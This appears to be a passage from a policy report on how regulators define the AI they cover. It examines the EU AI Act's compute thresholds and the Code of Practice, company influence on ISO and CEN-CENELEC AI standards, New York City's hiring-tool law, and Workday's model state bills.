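These are roughly the figures for the smallest versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The Llama 3 model is only slightly larger, but training it took more than eight times as much compute because the training used far more text.

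The Commission uses 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, up from the 10^22 it proposed in an earlier draft. The table adds a hypothetical larger model to show how all three numbers work.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^22 (draft)? | Above 10^23 (general-purpose)? | Above 10^25 (systemic risk)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Yes | No | No |
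| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The estimate for the first model, 8.4 × 10^22, is close enough to 10^23 that its margin of error matters. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.3 × 8.4 × 10^22, or about 1.09 × 10^23, which is above the threshold.

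### The guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually capable model can still qualify with less than 10^23.

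The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) invited replies from anyone with relevant expertise, particularly model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission also took advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre and showed a version of the guidelines to member states on 30 June.

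Between the draft and the final text, the Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23. It explained in a footnote that universities and non-profit groups had trained several of the small models behind the draft figure only for research. It decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that fewer models will be presumed to be general-purpose as a result.

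The change mainly helps small developers, whose models fall between the two numbers. The leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are far above both, so the change does not affect them. The footnote does not attribute the idea to any company. The Commission may have acted on a reply to the consultation, but its explanation is plausible even if it did not.

### What developers said about compute as a measure

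The AI Office called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but the best available measure for legal certainty. Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. The AI Office considered tests of ability still too immature to use for deciding which models the law covers.

Some developers' staff had helped make the case for a compute threshold. Researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that discussed compute as a simple, though crude, way to identify the models most in need of regulation. Such a threshold spares their employers arguments about which abilities count as dangerous, but it does not obviously favour them, since the largest developers are the first to cross it.

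Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory, disagreed, arguing in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, partly because better data and training methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. Like all developers, Cohere had an interest in the question, but independent evidence supports her basic point. The Commission accepts that algorithmic improvements may require it to change the threshold.

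The Commission's own examples show that a smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one. Recital 98 of the Act says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Of the eight unnamed models that the Commission used to justify the compute threshold of 10^23, one has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

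Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a bigger problem. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. It must count the compute used to generate the training examples if they are not public, but this can be much less. A distilled model may therefore be considerably more capable than one would expect from its official compute figure.

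### Access to the drafting of the Code of Practice

The guidelines specify which models the rules cover. A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, sets out how providers can comply with the rules, and signing it is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the Code with support from the AI Office, and the final version came out in July 2025.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in spring 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the drafting. Providers could attend separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and on large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The campaign groups argued that this had helped large companies weaken the Code.

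The Commission had announced the separate workshops when the process began. Its stated reason was that providers were the ones who would have to follow the Code, and it said it would share minutes with the other participants. The AI Office also stressed that more than 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere had contributed. The drafters presented each new version as a response to comments from this whole group.

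These replies explain the unequal access but do not refute the complaint. Drafters need to know whether a company can carry out a test they plan to require, and the company's engineers are the best people to ask. But a campaigner with one vote on an online question can't easily correct an engineer who exaggerates how hard a test would be. Minutes help only if they show what each company asked for and are published before the next draft.

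Access to the workshops did not satisfy every provider. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, and OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) describes the company as the first American developer to do so. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The workshops are evidence about the providers' duties more than about the definition, because Parliament and the Council had settled Article 3(63) and the 10^25 threshold before work on the Code began.

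### The thresholds in December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

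Pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold began before enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on local companies. They were two of the three governments that had opposed binding rules in 2023, and they were now trying to narrow them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the Code's drafting groups, also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to contest the classification. His support makes it harder to dismiss the request as a favour to industry.

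The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without reopening the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, even though tens of models were about to cross it.

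The 2026 amendments to the Act delayed the high-risk rules, added two bans and gave the AI Office more enforcement powers. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists no new compute threshold among the main changes, so the two existing thresholds very probably still apply in December 2026. The first, 10^23, indicates that a model is general-purpose, and the second, 10^25, creates a presumption of systemic risk.

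The delay matters because the Act defines the most capable models relative to one another, but the compute threshold is fixed. As developers use more compute, the presumption covers models further behind the best. Their providers can try to rebut it, but they must meet the extra duties until the Commission agrees. Raising the threshold would spare mid-sized developers such as Mistral this work and make little difference to the companies with the largest models.

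## Standards committees and their definitions of AI

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet goals such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Committees of engineers and other specialists write these standards for private organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC formed a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

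JTC 21 writes the harmonised standards for the Act. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Developers have a more direct role in this process than in a consultation, because their employees help write the standards.

### How a committee settles its wording

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. ISO takes a standard through six main stages:

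1. **Proposal.** Someone proposes a project, and the national bodies decide whether to start it.
2. **Working draft.** A working group of experts writes the text. An editor keeps the document, and a convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, and the working group decides how to answer them.
4. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote on a fuller draft and comment again.
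5. **Approval.** They vote on the final text, if a further vote is necessary.
6. **Publication.** ISO publishes the standard and later reviews it.

CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, holding a public enquiry and then a formal vote of their national members. The standards organisations don't pay the experts, but many do the work as part of salaried jobs at companies with an interest in the result.

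A company that sells software running on handwritten rules might want the definition of an AI system to say "learns from data" so that its product is not covered. Its employee could suggest those words when the working group calls for contributions. *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of JTC 21, cites an interview with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years. He said drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the draft's basic approach.

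An employee who edits the document has a further advantage, since the editor usually drafts the answers to other people's comments. If the working group still rejects the phrase, the employee can raise it again in a national "mirror committee", which decides the country's comments and vote. A company with offices in several countries can do this in each of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of realising that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions "all have the same line manager".

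The national vote limits one company's influence. ISO approves a draft only if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Delegates must also present the position their mirror committee agreed, whoever employs them. But most countries vote on wording that a few people wrote. An official active in one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company's employee therefore has the best chance of changing a definition early, in the working group.

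### The international vocabulary

SC 42 published its vocabulary, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989), in July 2022. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" to serve objectives people have defined. The OECD's 2023 definition differs in almost every part.

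| Part of the definition | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | OECD (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "engineered system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "generates outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
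| Effect | not mentioned | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| How systems differ | "varying levels of automation", in a note | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The ISO definition is much broader because it omits the word "infers". The bank manager's handwritten lending rules fit its wording, since they generate decisions for an objective that people defined. According to a note, an AI system "can use" techniques related to artificial intelligence, but it does not have to. The note is also circular, because the vocabulary defines artificial intelligence as the research and development of AI systems.

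The ISO definition is narrower in another respect, because it keeps "human-defined", which the OECD dropped from its definition in 2023. This wording still allows the old argument that chatbots fall outside the definition, though SC 42 plainly did not intend to exclude them.

The ISO vocabulary defines inference separately, as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. The premises can be facts, rules, models or raw data. The vocabulary also classes expert systems as AI, so a program like MYCIN is clearly an AI system under it, though the program's status under the AI Act is open to argument.

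"Autonomy" could cause more confusion. In ISO's vocabulary, a system is autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. Hardly any commercial product does this. The OECD and the EU use the word for a system that works with some independence from people, which is closer to what ISO calls automation. A company that applied ISO's meaning to the Act could conclude that almost nothing on the market is an AI system.

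### Who wrote the vocabulary

Wael Diab chairs SC 42, and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the committee's secretariat. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists Diab as vice president of AI, IoT standardization and strategy at Futurewei Technologies, a research arm of Huawei, a Chinese technology company that develops AI.

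Diab was also one of the eight outside experts whom the OECD thanked for helping the subgroups of its 2018–2019 expert group. The OECD listed him as chair of SC 42 and gave ISO as his organisation, without naming an employer. The two definitions are therefore not independent. They also share the phrase "a given set of human-defined objectives", which appeared in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and in the vocabulary three years later. SC 42 most likely took the phrase from the OECD, which published it first, but the OECD could have taken it from SC 42, which already existed in 2018. There is no evidence that Diab suggested it to either body.

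The OECD did borrow ISO's definition of a "model", a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD quoted it in the 2024 memorandum explaining its revised definition of AI. ISO had taken the definition from an older standard on another subject.

The published vocabulary credits SC 42 as a whole and names no editor. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven other entries in JTC 21's work programme that came from ISO and IEC. Six of them worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of SC 42's working groups. These roles are strong evidence that companies had access, but they do not connect any company to a phrase in the definition of an AI system. The OECD's text explains that definition at least as well as company influence does.

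SC 42 is now amending the vocabulary to cover generative AI. The draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds 17 definitions, including "generative AI system", "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt". National bodies voted on it between 25 August and 17 November 2025, and the listed publication date is 17 March 2027. The additions to the vocabulary's general AI terms don't change the definition of an AI system, so "human-defined" will probably remain in it.

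The draft defines an AI model as a "model (3.1.23) used in an AI system", where 3.1.23 is ISO's older definition of a model as a representation. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in many official texts, which describe a model only by its place in a system. The definition would not help a court decide whether a safety filter belongs to the model or to the software around it.

The draft's "foundation model" also differs from the EU's general-purpose model. ISO's definition covers models that developers can adapt to many tasks "in one or more domains", so a model that handles many tasks but only in chemistry could qualify. The EU's definition requires "significant generality". ISO sets no threshold for training compute.

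### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list. The Observatory found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and adding others whom colleagues' posts or conference biographies described as members.

| Employer or organisation | People | Share |
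|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee's membership. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. At least two members also worked for DIGITALEUROPE, which had lobbied for a narrower definition in the Act.

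Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, acknowledges that it could not confirm every membership and that its list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list belonged to the committee, the true share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. The group sees no reason to think that self-reporting favours one kind of member. But consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, so the method may overcount them.

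In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" in JTC 21. It later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission took this from a questionnaire that one of the committee's task groups had launched in March 2025. The Commission did not say how many people had answered, or whether "independents" included consultants.

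The classification of consultants could account for the whole disagreement. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted the 24 consultants as independent, the industry share would have fallen from 55% to 38%. Some may be independent, but consultants don't have to disclose their clients, and sources told the group that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. The online platform can't settle the matter because it records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

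There is little academic evidence on who participates in standards committees. For the international committees, Corporate Europe Observatory had to rely on a 2004 study of ISO standards, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. That study predates SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, by 13 years.

Some national bodies publish more about their membership. In France, more than half of the AI committee's members came from industry and 4% came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. In Britain, two of the committee's 89 members came from civil society. The membership of these bodies matters because they can vote, unlike the unions and consumer groups on JTC 21.

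### When the vocabulary and the Act disagree

JTC 21 uses the ISO vocabulary as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023, and DIN's *Information technology* names JTC 21 as the European committee responsible for the generative AI amendment. But a European standard is not automatically a harmonised one, and no standard can change the scope of a law. Article 3(1) determines whether the Act applies to a product. Where the ISO vocabulary conflicts with the Act, JTC 21 therefore has to follow the Act's meaning in harmonised standards, or the Commission can refuse to cite them. The Commission's checklist for reviewing drafts says they should be coherent with EU legislation and avoid interpreting legal requirements.

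ISO lists classification and regression as examples of AI tasks, so a credit score that uses logistic regression is an AI system in its vocabulary. Under the Commission's guidelines, the same score is apparently not AI. A bank could therefore defensibly describe the score as AI to a customer who asks about ISO standards and as ordinary software to a regulator.

JTC 21 has already had a conflict of this kind, over the word "risk". A Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the corresponding item at JTC 21. An expert who served on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pressed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the way to meet the Act's quality-management requirement.

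In the international standard, risk means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a lender's software wrongly rejects some applicants, ISO's approach lets the lender weigh the cost of fixing the error against the profit lost by leaving it. Under the Act, the harm to applicants counts even if fixing the error would cost more than it saves.

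The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and replacing the rest. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected large companies of delaying on purpose to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no proof.

This case is the clearest evidence that a standard can bring into law a definition that suits companies, and that the Commission can prevent this. AI developers asked the EU to accept a standard built on ISO's idea of risk, and the EU refused. The developers did not invent that idea, which ISO's general guidance on risk management had used since 2009. The Commission had seven officials registered with JTC 21 as observers, which helps to explain why it noticed the problem. Smaller differences in wording may be harder to notice. According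 to the committee's published work programme, more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts.

### Open committees and the cost of taking part

The standards organisations and the Commission defend the process as open. Anyone can apply to a national body to take part, and anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission also says that writing standards requires industry's technical knowledge. It has declined to extend its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

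As with the Code of Practice, the need for technical knowledge justifies including developers, but it does not show that a committee needs four people from one company or that their identities should be kept from outsiders.

Participants also need money and time. They may have to pay a national membership fee, and they typically cover their own travel and hotels. One member from a non-profit group waited nine months for access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that following the work and gathering her members' views was a full-time job. Few campaign groups can spare someone for that, while a multinational can assign several people who have worked on standards for decades.

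The EU partly funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, which has to cover all their standards work, not only AI. The money has had some effect. The small-business organisation convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But none of the four has a vote, and none has an automatic right to join the ISO and IEC committees, where many drafts begin.

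Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. Ireland's standards body held a JTC 21 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the host country chooses the venue and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. The number of people a company can send to routine drafting meetings probably affects the wording far more than the venue does.

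Secrecy makes all this harder to check. Working documents must stay inside the organisations involved, and a code of conduct restricts members from revealing the other participants' identities and employers. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the Commission argues that the ruling applies only after it has cited a standard. Outsiders can therefore see a draft at the public enquiry and read the final text, but not the exchanges in which the wording changed. Those exchanges would be the best evidence of whether a company's advice caused the changes.

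### The harmonised standards in late 2026

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, and the Commission replied that it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. It was worried about the delay and was considering guidance to fill the gap. It had no plans then to write its own "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute.

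The EU has since postponed the duties that the standards support. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and a second group has until August 2028. JTC 21 still appears to be at work, since the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, concerns standards that the committee is developing. The Commission has most likely still cited none of the standards. Developers must therefore prepare without the presumption of conformity, and companies on the committee have the advantage of knowing what the drafts contain.

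In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changing the rules for European standards in general. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time from six years to four, make it easier for small firms to take part, and allow wider use of specifications from other organisations. A shorter process would make it easier to follow a standard's development from start to finish. But if those other organisations include industry consortia, developers could bring in definitions they had already agreed among themselves.

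## New York City's hiring law and American state bills on automated decisions

Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how many companies escape them because of the definition. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023, and both researchers and government auditors have checked how employers responded.

The city council passed the law in late 2021. It forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

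impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

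New York City's hiring law covers tools "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023). To be covered, a tool must also produce a simplified output, such as a score, that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's effects, found no vendor selling a tool that fully replaced human judgement in hiring, so the law's reach depended on what "substantially assist" meant.

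### The rule's three versions

The city left that question to its consumer agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department published a first draft in September 2022 in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). It revised the draft that December in a second notice with the same title (2022) and settled the text the next April in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

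| Version | Weight of the tool's output | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| Law, 2021 | "substantially assist or replace" human decisions | machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI |
| September 2022 | the only factor, or weighted more than any other, or used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions | the same four, if a computer helps to set the inputs and their importance, and someone refines them through testing |
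| December 2022 | the same, without "or modify" | unchanged |
| April 2023 | unchanged | the same four, without the testing condition |

Each change narrowed the weight test. For example, the December draft would probably not cover a recruiter's use of a tool's score to lower an applicant's rating from 7 to 6, because this modifies a conclusion without overruling it.

Both 2022 drafts of the rule covered a tool only if its inputs and parameters were "refined through cross-validation or by using training and testing data". A vendor that fitted a formula to past hires and never tested it could have argued that the rule did not apply, so the condition would have rewarded careless work. The department removed the condition from the final rule and said it did so to expand the definition's scope.

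The final rule would probably cover even a spreadsheet formula for ranking applicants, provided that a statistical program had chosen its numbers. In this respect the city goes further than the European Commission, whose guidelines apparently exclude simple regression. An employer in New York has a better chance of escaping through the weight test. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by

total = 0.4 × software score + 0.4 × interview + 0.2 × references.

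The software accounts for 40% of the result, but the interview counts for just as much, so the rule does not cover the software. The rule would cover it if the employer used seven factors, with the software at 15% and the other six at slightly over 14% each. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) used the same two percentages to show how inconsistently the rule could apply.

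The weight test is less of a loophole when an employer uses a score to reject applicants before any interview, because the score may then be the only factor. The department added a sentence to the final rule confirming that a tool used only for early screening still needs an audit.

### What commenters asked for

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the September draft was narrower than the law it was supposed to explain. Under the draft, an employer could use several tools, give them equal weight and audit none of them. The group suggested leaving the phrase undefined or covering any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor in an employment decision". The New York Civil Liberties Union made the same objection about equal weights in testimony included among the comments on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022)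 page.

After the December draft, Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, asked the department to restore "or modify" and to cover tools that an employer uses as one criterion among several. It predicted that employers would describe every decision as a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor outweighed the rest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to cover a tool only if it was the sole factor. Both letters are in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023).

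Workday, which sells personnel software to more than half of the Fortune 500, took a milder position. Its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023) praised the December definition as "targeted in scope" and asked the department to keep it. The company objected to much of the rest of the proposal, including a ban on auditors employed by the vendor or the employer. HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, focused on audits and wanted vendors to supply them so that customers would not each need their own.

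A commenter named Mike Fetzer asked twice for a narrower list of techniques. His second comment, on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, recommended the definition of AI that Congress adopted in 2020, which came from the OECD.

| Request | Who made it | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the December weight test | Workday | Granted |
| Cover only tools that are the sole factor | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Refused |
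| Cover any "important or significant factor" | Center for Democracy and Technology | Refused |
| Restore "or modify" | Sanford Heisler Sharp | Refused |
| Remove statistical modelling and data analytics | Mike Fetzer | Refused |
| Use Congress's definition of AI | Mike Fetzer | Refused |
| Let employers use in-house auditors | Workday, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Refused |
| Stop testing combinations of sex and race | Workday | Refused |

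Vendors and employers lost most of these arguments, but they won the one that decided which tools the law covered. The comments can explain only a small part of that result, because the department had written the weight test before it invited comments on the rule. Its September notice gave no reason for the test. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the department that October that vendors and other commercial voices had dominated the discussion so far. Her comment is evidence that vendors had access, but it does not connect any of them to the wording of the test.

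There is better evidence of outside influence on the deletion of "or modify". The department wrote that issues raised in the comments had led to the December changes, and that it wanted the definition to be "focused". The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, thanked the department for using some of the institute's suggestions and welcomed the changes to the definitions. The civil-rights groups had asked for a broader test, so unless the department's own staff thought of the deletion, the idea almost certainly came from employers, vendors or their lawyers.

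### The study of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers started with employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, added large internship providers and companies already known to have published audits, and drew a random sample of 391. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

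The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. The sample leans towards employers of graduates, and the students could not see notices sent only to applicants because they did not apply for any jobs.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Others may not have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, may have hidden an unfavourable result, or may have posted the audit where the students did not find it. A missing notice has another possible explanation, since employers can send the notice by email. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break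 the law.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. These replies are consistent with the idea that the definition excluded many employers, but some of the 23 may have had no automated tools. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently believing that this exempted them, but the law also covers tools that outweigh every other factor.

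Almost all the published impact ratios looked good, with only nine of 386 below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Even an employer that accepts the definition has a reason to withhold an audit, because a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law.

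### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

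Weak enforcement must explain the gap between 17 and one, because the department and the auditors applied the same definition. It also helps explain why employers could withhold audits they had paid for. The law relies on complaints, but an applicant who has never heard of a tool has no reason to complain about it. The city also keeps no central register of audits. A broader definition would not have fixed either problem.

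The definition, however, let employers avoid the law without breaking it. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, concluded from the first draft that a tool was probably not covered unless it was the only or most significant factor. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) says the definition is why most employers could decide that the law did not apply to them. Better inspections would not have produced audits from an employer that actually gave the software and the interview equal weight.

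The definition also made enforcement harder. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Only the employer knows that weight, so the city cannot determine it from a website. According to a summary of the Comptroller's findings on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

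Nobody knows how many employers use the tools, so nobody can say how many of the missing audits each cause explains. The law also discouraged some employers from using the tools, an effect that cannot be measured by counting audits. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others also avoided them.

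### Workday and the "controlling factor"

State legislators have most often tried to regulate AI used in "consequential decisions", which affect people's livelihoods and opportunities, including jobs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *U.S. Legislation Report*. Such bills need a test for how much a tool contributes to a decision, and in 2024 several legislatures considered a test that Workday had promoted.

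The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compares a confidential model bill from Workday with bills introduced in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington in January and February 2024. The model bill covered a tool only if a company had developed and marketed it, or "specifically modified" it, to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". All six state bills used almost the same wording. Law360's *4 State AI Bills To Watch In 2nd Half Of 2024* (2024) quotes the Illinois bill as saying "a controlling factor", which is slightly broader because a decision could have more than one.

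New York City's rule applies to a tool based on how an employer uses it, while the model bill applies based on the purpose for which a company built, sold or modified the tool. A vendor that marketed its software as advice for recruiters could argue that the bill did not cover the software, even if some customers followed every recommendation.

Workday told The Record that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and remains accountable. The distinction is reasonable, since a person who disagrees with a score can prevent a bad decision, but only if that person really considers the case. A recruiter with 500 applications may open only the 20 that the software ranks highest, and the company can still truthfully say that a human made every hire.

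Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the line "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Critics argued that no company would admit that software controlled its hiring, and that the bills required no independent audit to check. The bills relied instead on impact assessments, which companies could carry out themselves. Workday called these assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that California's bill would give the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department a role in overseeing compliance.

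The evidence that Workday influenced these bills is unusually direct. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut said he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the model, and his bill matched parts of it nearly word for word. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release quoted a Workday executive who was "pleased to have contributed" to her bill. Workday denied lobbying on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. Legislators also copy one another. Shavers had spoken to a legislator in California, and Maroney ran a working group for lawmakers from many states.

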